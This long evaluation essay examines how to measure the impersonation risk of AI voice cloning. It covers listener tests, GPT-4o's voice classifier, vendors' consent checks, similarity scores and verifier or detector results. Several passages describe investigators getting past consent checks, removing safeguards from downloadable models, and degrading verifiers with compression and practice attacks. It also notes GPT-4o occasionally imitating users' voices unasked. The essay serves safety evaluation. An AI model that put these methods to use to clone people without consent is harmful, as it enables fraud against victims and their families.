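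Human listeners and automatic verifiers may judge a skilled impersonator differently. *Vulnerability issues in Automatic Speaker Verification (ASV) systems*, a review of attacks, describes a test of a professional Swedish impersonator in which listeners' judgements correlated weakly with a verifier's scores. The review attributes this to the melody and timing of speech, which people pay attention to and verifiers ignore. One impersonator is very little evidence, and newer verifiers may pick up some of these cues. But if this explanation is right, a generator that copies someone's way of speaking could fool that person's relatives even when its similarity scores are low.

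### Cost, ethics and ageing results

Human testing is slower than computing a cosine similarity, but it can be inexpensive. Barrington and colleagues paid their 604 listeners $5 each for about 40 judgements, or roughly 13 cents per judgement before platform fees. Estimating a success rate of around 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 independent judgements. A real test needs more because one person's answers resemble each other, but the cost is still small for a company about to release a major model.

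Ethics is a more serious obstacle, particularly for tests that give people no warning. A fake call from a relative in trouble could badly frighten someone who never agreed to take part. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to receive a test call sometime in the next few months. The researchers would get permission from the person whose voice they clone and explain everything as soon as the call ends. These volunteers would be warier than the general public but probably much less wary than people who know that half the clips are fake.

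The listeners in these studies are rarely typical. Those in Wang, Chen and colleagues' study were all between 18 and 30, those in Müller and Choong's chose to play a game about deepfakes, and ten people supplied 30% of the judgements in *VIPBench*. It is somewhat reassuring that Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners were aged 18 to 77, found no significant effect of age in either test, and that leaving out the ten most active listeners in *VIPBench* did not change its ranking of encoders. But neither result shows that a volunteer at a computer is as easy to fool as a frightened parent.

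Results also go out of date quickly, because both generators and people change. Müller and Choong could compare their results with those from 2021 only because they kept the same game, and even then the generators were different. A better design would include clones from one old generator in every round of testing. If people became better at spotting those clones, an evaluator would know that people had changed and could allow for that when judging clones from newer generators.

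## The case for testing the released product and its safeguards

The magician who cloned President Biden's voice for the New Hampshire calls used a commercial service and did not have to train a model. AI developers tend to focus on such products when they consider impersonation. A model may be able to copy almost anybody, but most people only use a product built on it, and the company decides which voices to offer, who may upload a recording and which outputs to block. If no user can reach a capability, it does no harm, so developers test the product with its safeguards switched on.

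### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI worried that some users would commit fraud if they could upload a clip of someone and ask for speech in that voice. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, GPT-4o also imitated users' voices on rare occasions without being asked.

OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had created with actors, and trained the model to use them. It also added an output classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen preset. OpenAI measured the classifier in two ways:

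precision = departures from the preset voice that it flags / everything it flags

recall = departures that it flags / all departures

Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and recall was 1.0 in both. The departures included speech in other preset voices, clips where the model copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of real people.

Perfect recall is a good result, but OpenAI does not report how many samples it used. A classifier that caught 300 departures out of 300 could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common departures were in the test. If they made up half the clips, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal ones. If only one real conversation in a thousand contained a departure, the same classifier would interrupt about 42 normal conversations for each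 one that contained a departure.

Neither figure measures how convincing an imitation would be. Any voice other than the chosen preset counts as a departure, so a perfect copy of the user counts the same as a poor one. The card's section on voice generation gives no similarity scores or acceptance rates for the imitations. OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk is "minimal", meaning that users will rarely hear an unapproved voice. That could be true however well or badly the model clones voices.

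This kind of classifier has an advantage over a detector because it needs only a short list of approved voices and doesn't have to recognise every possible fake. But it is no use for a product meant to create new voices.

### Consent checks

A company that sells voice cloning needs a way to check whether the person being cloned has agreed. According to OpenAI's current developer instructions, eligible customers can now create a voice from a recording of up to 60 seconds. The speaker must also record a consent statement, and the system rejects the request if the voices in the two recordings don't match.

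Google released a similar feature in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that the system copies a voice from a 30-second sample after matching it to a spoken consent recording. Google adds a watermark to the audio, which may help identify a clone later but does not prevent cloning. Microsoft also uses a recorded consent statement to verify that the speaker is the person whose voice is being copied.

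A check that compares two voices is a speaker verifier, so an evaluator can test it with the same three kinds of trial as a bank's verifier, including trials with cloned voices. OpenAI's instructions don't include error rates for any of these trials. Repeated attempts matter a great deal because an attacker who passes once has a stored voice that can read any number of scripts. If a check wrongly accepted 5% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of passing at least once.

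In March 2025, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tested some of these checks in an assessment of six voice cloning products. It reports in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), the investigators used existing audio of an employee, and ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI and Descript had stronger checks. NBC Miami reports that the investigators easily got around Resemble AI's, but that Descript's were somewhat effective.

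Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, the study relied partly on companies' own reports, and some companies did not reply. These limitations would be serious problems for a ranking of the whole industry but matter less for the main finding, since one unauthorised clone is enough to show that a tick-box doesn't prevent unauthorised cloning.

Consumer Reports tested how easily someone could obtain a voice clone from six companies. Barrington and colleagues separately tested how good the clones from one of those companies, ElevenLabs, are, and found that listeners mistook them for the target about 80% of the time. The two results together are much more worrying than either alone.

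The results of such tests can quickly go out of date because products change. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested Speechify more recently. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July, reports that the service did not verify consent for either a private person or a public figure. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire message. The complaint argues for legal action, and it demonstrates that such cloning is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds.

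In August, Speechify changed the version of its service that other companies build into their own software. Speechify's *API*, a notice to those companies, says the service now refuses a request if the consent recording and the sample have different speakers. The error code for this refusal already existed, and "what is new is that it fires." Anyone who had judged the product by its list of error codes would have assumed this check was working when it wasn't. The Federation tested Speechify's own website, so the notice does not show whether the company has fixed the problems found there.

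### Impersonation in safety reports and risk frameworks

Newer safety reports do not always contain more evidence than OpenAI's did in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that creates and edits video with sound. It describes automated tests, specialist teams that tried to find weaknesses, output filters and a watermark, but gives no results. The model can also change what people say in a video, an ability Google is restricting "for now" while it works out how to offer it responsibly. The restriction may well be prudent, but a bank that identifies customers by video call cannot learn from the card how convincing the altered speech would be.

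Large developers also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangers they track most closely and how those dangers affect release. The framework OpenAI applied to GPT-4o covered cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, but not impersonation. The web version of the *GPT-4o System Card* rates persuasion borderline medium and the other three categories low. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI treats voice cloning as a problem for the product's safeguards. Its 2025 revision of the framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category and did not add impersonation. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers harmful manipulation, which a clone might assist, but has no separate category for impersonation.

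These frameworks mainly address catastrophes. The Federation's complaint cites official figures showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, whether or not the scams used AI. That is a lot of money, but far below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, so it is reasonable to leave impersonation off the list. However, a developer can then follow its framework fully without ever measuring how well its model clones people.

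### Measuring added risk

A developer can also defend a release by comparing the model with tools already available. If criminals can download a good voice cloner today, a second one of the same quality adds little to what they can do. OpenAI made a related claim when it concluded that GPT-4o's voice feature "doesn't meaningfully increase" the risks in its framework.

To test a claim like this for impersonation, an evaluator can run the new model and the best existing tool against the same verifier at the same operating point:

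added success = new model's attack acceptance rate − best existing tool's attack acceptance rate

The two tools should also be tested with the same amount of recorded speech. Hong and colleagues measured 82.7% for Bert-VITS2 using twenty minutes of speech, so a new model that reached 85% from the same recordings would add 2.3 percentage points. A model that reached 80% from three seconds of speech would appear to add nothing, even though it would put anyone who has recorded a voicemail greeting at risk.

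An evaluator would need about 4,000 independent clones from each generator to reliably detect a difference as small as 85% versus 82.7%. Finding no significant difference in a test with a few hundred clones is therefore weak evidence that the new model adds no risk.

Acceptance rates also don't measure how easy a product is to use. Free cloning software already existed in January 2024, yet the magician used a paid service. An easier product may attract people who would never have installed the free software, and so increase fraud even if its clones are no better. Testers could measure ease of use by giving people without technical training an afternoon to clone a consenting volunteer, some with the new product and some with existing tools, and comparing how many succeed.

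Another problem is that the baseline rises with each better model. If five companies each release a model that raises the acceptance rate by three points over the previous best, each can call its own contribution small, but the rate will have risen by fifteen points. Keeping one old generator in every test, as in listening tests, would reveal the total.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A product test is useful only if the safeguards stay on. People who download a model may be able to remove its safeguards, and a consent check on a company's server doesn't affect their copies. ZONOS3-Mini, the small cloning model that Clark and colleagues describe, can run in a phone's browser. Antipov (2026), in *Клонирование голоса перебралось в телефон*, points out that misuse is harder to control when people can generate speech without contacting the developer's servers. For a model like this, evaluators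 need to know how well its clones impersonate people when no safeguards are in place.

The following invented figures show how much this can matter. An unauthorised request is an attempt to clone someone without their consent.

| | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Clones that a verifier accepts | 80% | 50% |
| Unauthorised requests that produce a clone, safeguards on | 5% | 5% |
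| Unauthorised requests that produce an accepted clone, safeguards on | 4% | 2.5% |
| Unauthorised requests that produce an accepted clone, safeguards removed | Users cannot do this | 50% |

(The third row assumes that clones that get past the safeguards are as good as the rest.) The downloadable model seems safer with safeguards on, but it is by far the more useful tool for fraud for anyone who can remove them, even though its clones are worse.

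The developer of a hosted model can reply that this argument applies to other developers' products. As long as nobody outside the company can run the model without its safeguards, the 80% figure overstates the danger to the public. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2024 framework, which based deployment decisions on a model's risk rating after safeguards. A developer can also improve a hosted product after release, as Speechify did, but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

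I find this reply persuasive for a product as it stands today, but companies also loosen their restrictions.

OpenAI offered only preset voices in 2024 and now lets selected customers clone voices from recordings. Google says its limit on altering speech in videos is temporary. Availability also varies by place. *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google blocks voice replication in its AI Studio tool in several regions, including the UK, India and Texas. Two testers in different countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

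A measurement of the underlying model stays valid when the company changes its rules. It also shows how much depends on the safeguards. A consent check that fails 5% of the time is a much more serious problem if the clones nearly always fool people than if they rarely do.

Outsiders usually can't test a hosted model without its safeguards, because they get the same product as everyone else. The developer has to run the test or give evaluators a version without the safeguards. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-4o. Its first ten outside testers worked on early versions of the model, and OpenAI lists the first safeguards only at a later stage. The last group, of 65 testers, used the real iPhone app. The first group could have asked the model to imitate consenting volunteers and checked the results with a verifier.

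## What a single similarity percentage does and does not show

Measurements of voice cloning are often reported to the public as a single percentage, with no explanation of the method. A long-lived example comes from *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by McAfee, which sells security software. Its researchers used a free tool to copy a colleague's voice from three to four seconds of speech and estimated the result at an 85% match. With more effort and training data, they reached an estimated 95%.

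According to a note at the end of the report, the researchers rated each clone's likeness as low (less than 60%), medium (60–85%) or high (85% or more). They considered the sound of the voice, its pace, rhythm and breathing, and even stutters. The note doesn't mention an encoder, a verifier or outside listeners. The 85% therefore means roughly that some researchers placed one clone of one person on the border between medium and high.

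That is fair evidence that a free tool could produce a convincing clone in 2023, but it doesn't show how often clones succeed. McAfee's press release did specify that the match came from "one instance", but elsewhere in the report McAfee called the 95% figure "accuracy", and other writers have since applied that word to the 85%. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* lists "85% accuracy" from three seconds of audio among its key takeaways. CaraComp's *3 Seconds of Your Voice Is All a Scammer Needs* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, gives "roughly 85% accuracy". Accuracy usually means a share of correct answers, so a reader could easily conclude that 85 clones in 100 succeed or that 85 people in 100 fall for them, neither of which McAfee measured.

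### Real voices score well below 100%

Scores from an encoder are at least measurements, but they are just as easy to misread. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity between real recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, using 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs. The same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

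By this measure, two genuine recordings of the same person are on average "66% similar". A clone that scores 0.66 is therefore as close to its target as another genuine recording typically is, although someone who read the score as a mark out of 100 would think it a mediocre imitation. Kim and colleagues used the ranges to interpret their own results. They trained a speech generator to stop copying ten particular people, and its average similarity to those people fell from 0.708 to 0.169. The training had worked, since 0.169 is near the top of the usual range for strangers.

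The percentage also depends on the formula used to convert the cosine. Xiang and colleagues multiply it by 100 in some of their tables, which would turn the same-speaker average of 0.66 into 66%. If a vendor instead mapped the range from −1 to 1 onto 0% to 100%, that average would become 83% and the average for strangers about 55%.

Neither version is a probability. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization*, the paper on imitations made from preset voices, compared 6,000 pairs of different speakers using ECAPA-TDNN, and the highest score was 0.554. Two genuine recordings that scored 0.56 would score higher than every one of those pairs, so 0.56 does not mean there is a 44% chance that they came from different people. If one recording is a clone, the chance that the target was speaking in it is zero, even at the same score. Converting a score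 to a probability requires calibration and some estimate of how often the voice is a clone or belongs to someone else.

### Clones that outscore the real person

If 100% meant a perfect copy, no clone could score higher than the target's own voice. Several do. Clones from Xiang and colleagues' model outscored real English recordings, as described earlier, and *PilotTTS* (2026) reports a larger gap on the same benchmark. Its clones score 0.815 in English and 0.862 in Chinese, whereas Xiang and colleagues give 0.734 and 0.755 for real recordings. (*PilotTTS* does not name the encoder where it describes the measure, but its scores for two rival models, Seed-TTS and F5-TTS, are identical to the WavLM scores that Xiang and colleagues list.)

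A clone that scores higher than a real recording of the target does not resemble the target more closely in any sense that would matter to a victim. Copying the clip it is compared with raises its score. Training may raise the score further, since Xiang and colleagues rewarded their model in its last training stage for similarity as measured by a speaker-verification network.

Human raters can also score clones as more similar to a speaker's recording than other real recordings of that speaker. Kim and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the similarity of two recordings from 1 to 5. Clones from the original generator averaged 4.47, while other real recordings of the same speakers averaged 3.70. The instructions told raters to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise as well as the speaker, and a clone copies all of these from the recording it imitates. This advantage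 probably helps little in a scam call, because a parent who answers the phone has no recording to compare the caller with.

### The same clones with different encoders

Going by Mikheev and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, a journalist could truthfully call the XTTS-v2 clones 58%, 82% or 92% similar to their targets, depending on the encoder. The encoder also affects the ranking, as XTTS-v2 came last of seven models with ECAPA-TDNN but fourth with WavLM.

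Comparing each score with the same encoder's score for real speech helps but does not remove the disagreement. These are some of Xiang and colleagues' English results, with ERes2Net, another speaker-verification network, as the second encoder.

| Speech | WavLM | ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| F5-TTS | 0.647 | 0.742 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 0.786 | 0.771 |
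| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.762 | 0.815 |

F5-TTS scores well below real speech when similarity is measured with WavLM, but equals it when measured with ERes2Net. VoxCPM2 scores higher than real speech with one encoder and lower with the other. Xiang and colleagues, whose own model is in the last row, suggest that the two encoders capture different aspects of similarity.

Naming the encoder may not be enough to interpret a score, because researchers use several versions of WavLM. The preset-voice paper used one version to compare each target with the closest of ten preset voices, before any imitation, and the scores averaged 0.703. With ECAPA-TDNN, the same voices averaged 0.129, barely above the 0.100 for strangers. Kim and colleagues used another WavLM-based encoder, with which strangers averaged 0.09 and 0.70 would be a good score for two recordings of one person. A WavLM similarity of 0.70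 could therefore describe an excellent clone or the wrong voice, depending on the version used.

*An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) deals with this by plotting each encoder's results separately and warning readers not to compare values between them. Another option is to report where a clone falls between strangers and the real person:

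relative similarity = (clone − strangers) / (same person − strangers)

All three scores have to come from the same encoder. The result is 0.98 for Kim and colleagues' original generator, whose clones of other LibriSpeech speakers averaged 0.649, and about 0.55 for the imitations in the preset-voice paper, which averaged 0.419 with ECAPA-TDNN. Comparing these results is fairer than comparing 0.649 with 0.419, though the two studies used different speakers and each result is still an average.

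### What the average leaves out

Hong and colleagues measured the acceptance rates given earlier at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.01%, and they report an average similarity with each one.

| Generator | Average similarity | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |

The averages put the generators in the right order but give a poor idea of how much the generators differ. Average similarity rises by only 0.12 from RVC to Bert-VITS2, while the acceptance rate nearly doubles.

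This is probably because many of the clones score close to the threshold, so a small improvement carries many of them over it. Hong and colleagues report neither the threshold nor how widely the scores vary. If the scores for each generator follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.11 fit the results well, giving acceptance rates of 42%, 57% and 82%. With these values, raising the average score from 0.20 to 0.32 would raise acceptance only from almost nothing to about 1%. A gain of 0.12 can therefore have a small or large effect on acceptance, depending on the starting average.

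The spread of similarity scores can matter as much as their average. Suppose two generators produce clones with an average similarity of 0.60, and the scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.05 for generator A and 0.15 for generator B, so B's clones are less consistent.

| Threshold | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84% | 63% |
| 0.65 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 16% |

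At a threshold of 0.65, the average clone from either generator fails. A clone from A must score one standard deviation above average to pass, while a clone from B needs only a third of a standard deviation, so the share of clones that pass is more than twice as high for B. When the threshold is below the average, A does better because B's scores vary more and a larger share of them fall below the threshold. A third generator that was as consistent as A but had a higher average, 0.62, would get 27% of its clones past the 0.65 threshold. That is a smaller share than B's, so it would be less of a threat to that verifier despite its higher average similarity.

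The cause of the spread also matters. McAfee's researchers found that people with an unusual pace, rhythm or style of speaking were harder to clone. If all of B's spread came from differences between people, 37% of targets would have clones that always passed at that threshold, and everyone else's clones would always fail. If it all came from differences between clips, every target would be at risk, with 37% of their clones passing. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by reporting results for each target as well as for all clones together.

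### One set of clones at four thresholds

The preset-voice paper shows how much the threshold matters when nothing else changes. It reports a single average similarity, 0.419, but tests the imitations at four operating points.

| Operating point | Threshold | Real person accepted | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR of 5% | 0.302 | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| Equal error rate (EER) of 1.0% | 0.410 | 99.0% | 51.7% |
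| FAR of 1% | 0.417 | 98.1% | 47.6% |
| FAR of 0.1% | 0.527 | 95.1% | 11.6% |

A lenient verifier accepts nearly nine in ten of the voices described as "42% similar", so a low percentage does not mean they are harmless. The strictest setting rejects most of them, but it also rejects about one in twenty genuine speakers. Its threshold is only a rough estimate, because a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1% corresponds to six of the 6,000 pairs of different speakers.

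The last column gives the percentage of speakers, not clips. For each of the 147 targets, the paper averages the scores of 100 imitated sentences and compares that average with the threshold, so 51.7% means that the average passed for 76 targets. A bank's verifier would normally judge one clip at a time. Single clips' scores vary more than averages do, so more than 11.6% of clips would probably pass at the strictest threshold, and fewer than 89.1% would probably pass at the most lenient one. The invented generators show the same effect, since the extra spread raises the pass rate when the threshold is above the average score and lowers it when the threshold is below.

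This paper's results also provide a check on whether the bell curve is realistic. The confidence interval for the average similarity implies that the 147 speakers' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A bell curve with that spread predicts acceptance rates of 90%, 54%, 51% and 11%, all within four percentage points of the measured rates. For these voices, the average, the spread and the verifier's threshold were together enough to estimate the acceptance rate quite well, though the average alone would have been of little use.

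### How people interpret the numbers

*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, an Italian study of face matching, found no earlier work that had systematically examined how similarity percentages affect people's performance. Police officers nevertheless see these percentages, sometimes with instructions to ignore them.

Police arrested Robert Dillon for a crime in a city he had never visited, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In his Florida lawsuit, he says that a face recognition system had returned him as a "93% match". *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* points out that this figure is not a probability.

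The difference between similarity and probability is especially important in a search because the database can be so large. Suppose that only one stranger in 100,000 would score 93% or higher against a suspect's picture. A search of ten million people's photos would still produce about 100 such strangers. However, the case does not show that the percentage misled anyone. The police might have done the same if the system had reported a match without a percentage.

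Experiments on face matching suggest that showing people only a verdict can be worse than showing them a score. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people decided whether two pictures showed the same person, with help from software that made no mistakes on those pictures. One in ten pairs showed different people. In one experiment, participants saw a score from 0 to 1 and knew that the software counted anything above 0.5 as a match. In another, they saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software improved accuracy by a similar, moderate amount in both experiments, and people often overruled it. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on pairs that showed different people.

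Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, also found that verdicts influence people. They asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, some labelled with an earlier decision about whether the faces matched. The labels shifted the volunteers' judgements, regardless of whether the decision supposedly came from a person or a computer.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about voice cloning, because the participants judged individual faces, not how dangerous a generator was. But they do suggest that replacing every similarity score with "accepted" or "rejected" would not prevent misunderstanding.

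### Is an acceptance rate any better?

Researchers who score resemblance can fairly object that an acceptance rate is also a single number, and that it conceals the threshold. The abstract of the preset-voice paper gives its result as 52% and correctly adds that the verifier was at its equal-error point. If a news story left out that detail, "52% of clones fool voice checks" would be no more informative than "85% accuracy", because the same voices could have produced a figure of 12% or 89% at a different threshold.

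An acceptance rate needs less context than an average similarity. When reported with the name of the verifier and its error rates on genuine speech, an acceptance rate shows how often that system, at that setting, accepted the clones. An average similarity doesn't show this even when the encoder is named, because the reader also needs the threshold and the spread of the scores. For a reader who will see only one sentence, "a verifier set to admit one stranger in 10,000 accepted 83% of the clones" is therefore much more useful than "the clones were 68% similar", even though both describe Hong and colleagues' results for Bert-VITS2.

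Developers can provide both measures in a technical report by publishing every clone's score, along with scores for genuine pairs from the same speaker and from different speakers. Readers could then calculate the average, the spread and the acceptance rate at any threshold. This would take almost no extra work. In Mikheev and colleagues' benchmark, it would mean publishing 674 clone scores for each model and encoder, plus the scores for genuine pairs.

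It is still disputed whether average similarity is a good enough substitute when nobody has run an acceptance test. Hong and colleagues' results can't settle this because they cover only three generators, and the similarities and acceptances appear to come from the same verifier, so the two were almost bound to agree. In a better test, researchers would score clones from perhaps thirty generators with one encoder, then use each generator's average to predict how often several verifiers built on other encoders would accept its clones. They would set each verifier's threshold on genuine speech before seeing any clones. If the average alone predicted acceptance to within a few percentage points, developers could reasonably keep reporting it alone. If the predictions were accurate only when they also used the spread of the scores, developers should report the spread too. If the predictions were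 still inaccurate, developers would have to run acceptance tests.

An experiment on readers would be easier still. Researchers could take results with known acceptance rates and randomly assign bank fraud staff and AI model reviewers to see them in one of several formats. One group might see only "68% similar", another the same score beside the average for real recordings, and a third the acceptance rate at a different threshold. Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 clones would get past a particular verifier. If the people who saw only "68% similar" estimated about as accurately as the rest, the case against quoting it alone would be much weaker.

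## Whether a success rate holds for other systems and more determined attackers

An acceptance rate describes clones made with a certain amount of effort and tested on one system. A bank reading a developer's report probably runs a different verifier, may run a detector as well, and hears its customers over the phone. Its attackers may also put more effort into each victim than the evaluators did. Results against verifiers seem to carry over to other systems better than results against detectors do, but neither carries over reliably.

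### An old generator and new detectors

In the ASVspoof 5 test, the attack that was hardest to detect depended on the kind of detector. One of the sixteen attacks, A19, used MaryTTS, a program that cuts the target's recordings into short pieces and joins them into new sentences. This method is much older than neural speech generation. Wang and colleagues report that MaryTTS was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition, where teams could train detectors only on specified data, while two recent neural generators were among the easiest. In the open condition, where most leading teams used large pretrained speech models, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect and YourTTS, a neural generator that anyone can download, was the hardest.

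The training data may explain much of the difference. The eight generators that supplied clones for training were all neural text-to-speech systems that used the same type of vocoder, HiFi-GAN. A detector trained only on their output could do well by learning the traces that HiFi-GAN leaves, which are absent from speech made of real fragments. But this can't be the whole explanation, because YourTTS also uses HiFi-GAN.

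Verifiers have given more consistent results for this method. For clones, Wang and colleagues report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the verifier rejects the right person as often as it accepts a clone. A higher EER means a more dangerous attack. The organisers' verifier had an EER of 5.2% against strangers and 49.8% against MaryTTS, the highest for any attack. Five years earlier, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reported that a generator of the same kind was also the most damaging on a different database, with an EER of 64.5%. This consistency makes sense because a verifier tests identity, and joined fragments of the target's speech still carry the target's voice.

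At its ordinary threshold, the verifier can accept a much larger share of clones than these EERs. XTTS, another public generator, had an EER of 31.9% against the same verifier. If the scores of clones and genuine speakers follow bell curves of equal width, the verifier would accept about 75% of the XTTS clones at the threshold where it rejects 5.2% of genuine speakers.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

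Hong and colleagues trained a detector on clones from the three generators they had used against their verifier. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers with the same generators, but rose to 24.84% on speech they collected from eight generators not used in its training.

That is a large increase, but the second test was small, with 157 real clips and 169 artificial ones. Sampling error alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. Some twenty clips per generator is also too few to tell which of the eight caused the increase. Most of the artificial clips came from closed or demonstration-only models. Developers tend to choose good examples for demonstrations, so these clips may have been harder to detect than the generators' typical output.

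The same detector did much better on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021, with EERs of 3.48% and 4.59%, even though its training data was in Mandarin. Hong and colleagues present this as a test of language, but it is also evidence that detectors do not always fail on unfamiliar generators. They suggest that the newest systems are harder to detect because they produce more natural rhythm and breathing and leave different traces.

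Age can't be the only factor. After the ASVspoof 5 challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the makers of the top five detectors in the open condition to test them on other collections, and four accepted. The table gives the EERs.

| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
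| ASVspoof 2021, phone calls | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, online audio | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| Clips of celebrities and politicians | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Detectors that did well on clones from 2024 had about three times the error rate on clones from 2015. The older clones were presumably cruder, but they came from different generators and recordings, which seems to have been enough to raise the error rate. The table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

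The four detectors also do badly on different datasets. T43 is the worst of them on the 2019 data and the best on the celebrity clips. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a standard penalty to a detector's score to allow for new conditions. Mixing training data helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained one type of detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data and tested each resulting detector on fourteen collections. The EER for all the collections together ranged from 12.7% to 26.0%, and no combination gave acceptable results on every collection.

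When a developer tests an unreleased model, the realistic case is a detector that has not trained on the model's output, because no outside detector can have done so unless the developer has shared some.

### Phone lines and compression

Most services receive speech that a phone network or an app has compressed. Wang and colleagues passed genuine and cloned recordings through several codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission or storage. Some codecs also removed the high frequencies, as an ordinary phone line does. The table gives EERs for the organisers' verifier and their version of the AASIST detector.

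| Speech tested against the right person's | Verifier, uncompressed | Verifier, compressed | Detector, uncompressed | Detector, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 2.2% | 6.0% | – | – |
| XTTS clones | 17.1% | 33.1% | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| YourTTS clones | 26.7% | 39.2% | 23.2% | 35.1% |
| MaryTTS clones | 52.5% | 48.2% | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| All sixteen attacks | 23.1% | 30.2% | 25.3% | 30.6% |

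(An EER above 50% means that the system gives most clones higher scores than it gives most genuine recordings.)

Compression nearly doubles the verifier's EER for XTTS and multiplies the detector's by nine, but it does not make the clones better imitations. It brings all the verifier's scores closer together, so the verifier also gets worse at telling the right person from strangers. Whether more clones get in depends on where the bank sets its threshold. If it keeps the old threshold, it may reject more customers and accept no more clones. If it lowers the threshold because customers are complaining, it will accept more clones too. An evaluator who wants to predict results over the phone should therefore set the threshold on compressed genuine speech and compress the clones in the same way.

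Wang and colleagues found that Encodec, a codec that compresses speech with a neural network, made detection harder than any conventional codec did. Neural codecs rebuild sound in much the same way as the vocoder in a cloning system and can leave similar traces, so a detector that looks for those traces may flag a real customer whose app uses such a codec. If apps adopt neural codecs widely, operators will have to relax their detectors or accept more false alarms, and either way today's detection rates would no longer hold.

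### More speech and more effort

An attacker can also improve the odds by collecting more of the target's speech. Of the three hypothetical attackers in ASVspoof 5, one has ten seconds of speech from the enrolment session, and the other two have 30 seconds and 20 minutes from elsewhere. Comparing the first two would mostly test the effect of the recording session, and comparing the last two would test the effect of quantity. Wang and colleagues tried many amounts of speech and kept these three because they led to "substantially different" performance from their stand-in verifier. They expected ten seconds from the enrolment session to work better than 20 minutes from elsewhere, but their paper doesn't give separate success rates for the three attackers, so readers can't check this.

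How much it helps to have more speech from the target probably depends on the generator. MaryTTS can only use sounds that occur in its recordings of the target, so more speech gives it more to choose from. A zero-shot system may gain little after the first few seconds, as in Mikheev and colleagues' tests. Hong and colleagues gave all three of their generators 20 minutes of speech per person, although they say GPT-SoVITS needs only 30 seconds to two minutes. Their 56.2% acceptance rate for GPT-SoVITS might be nearly as high with one minute of speech, or much lower. A developer could find out by testing the same targets with 3 seconds, 30 seconds and 20 minutes of speech.

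Attackers can also practise on stand-in systems. The people who made the harder ASVspoof 5 clones could submit samples to an online platform that scored them with a stand-in verifier and detectors. They generally tried variations and kept the best-scoring ones. Three of the five contributors raised the stand-ins' error rates this way. Most made only modest use of the platform, probably because of the cost and because what to change was not obvious, so these results are closer to a minimum than to what a patient attacker could achieve. Wang and colleagues warn that it would be "unwise to assume" that real attackers never do the same.

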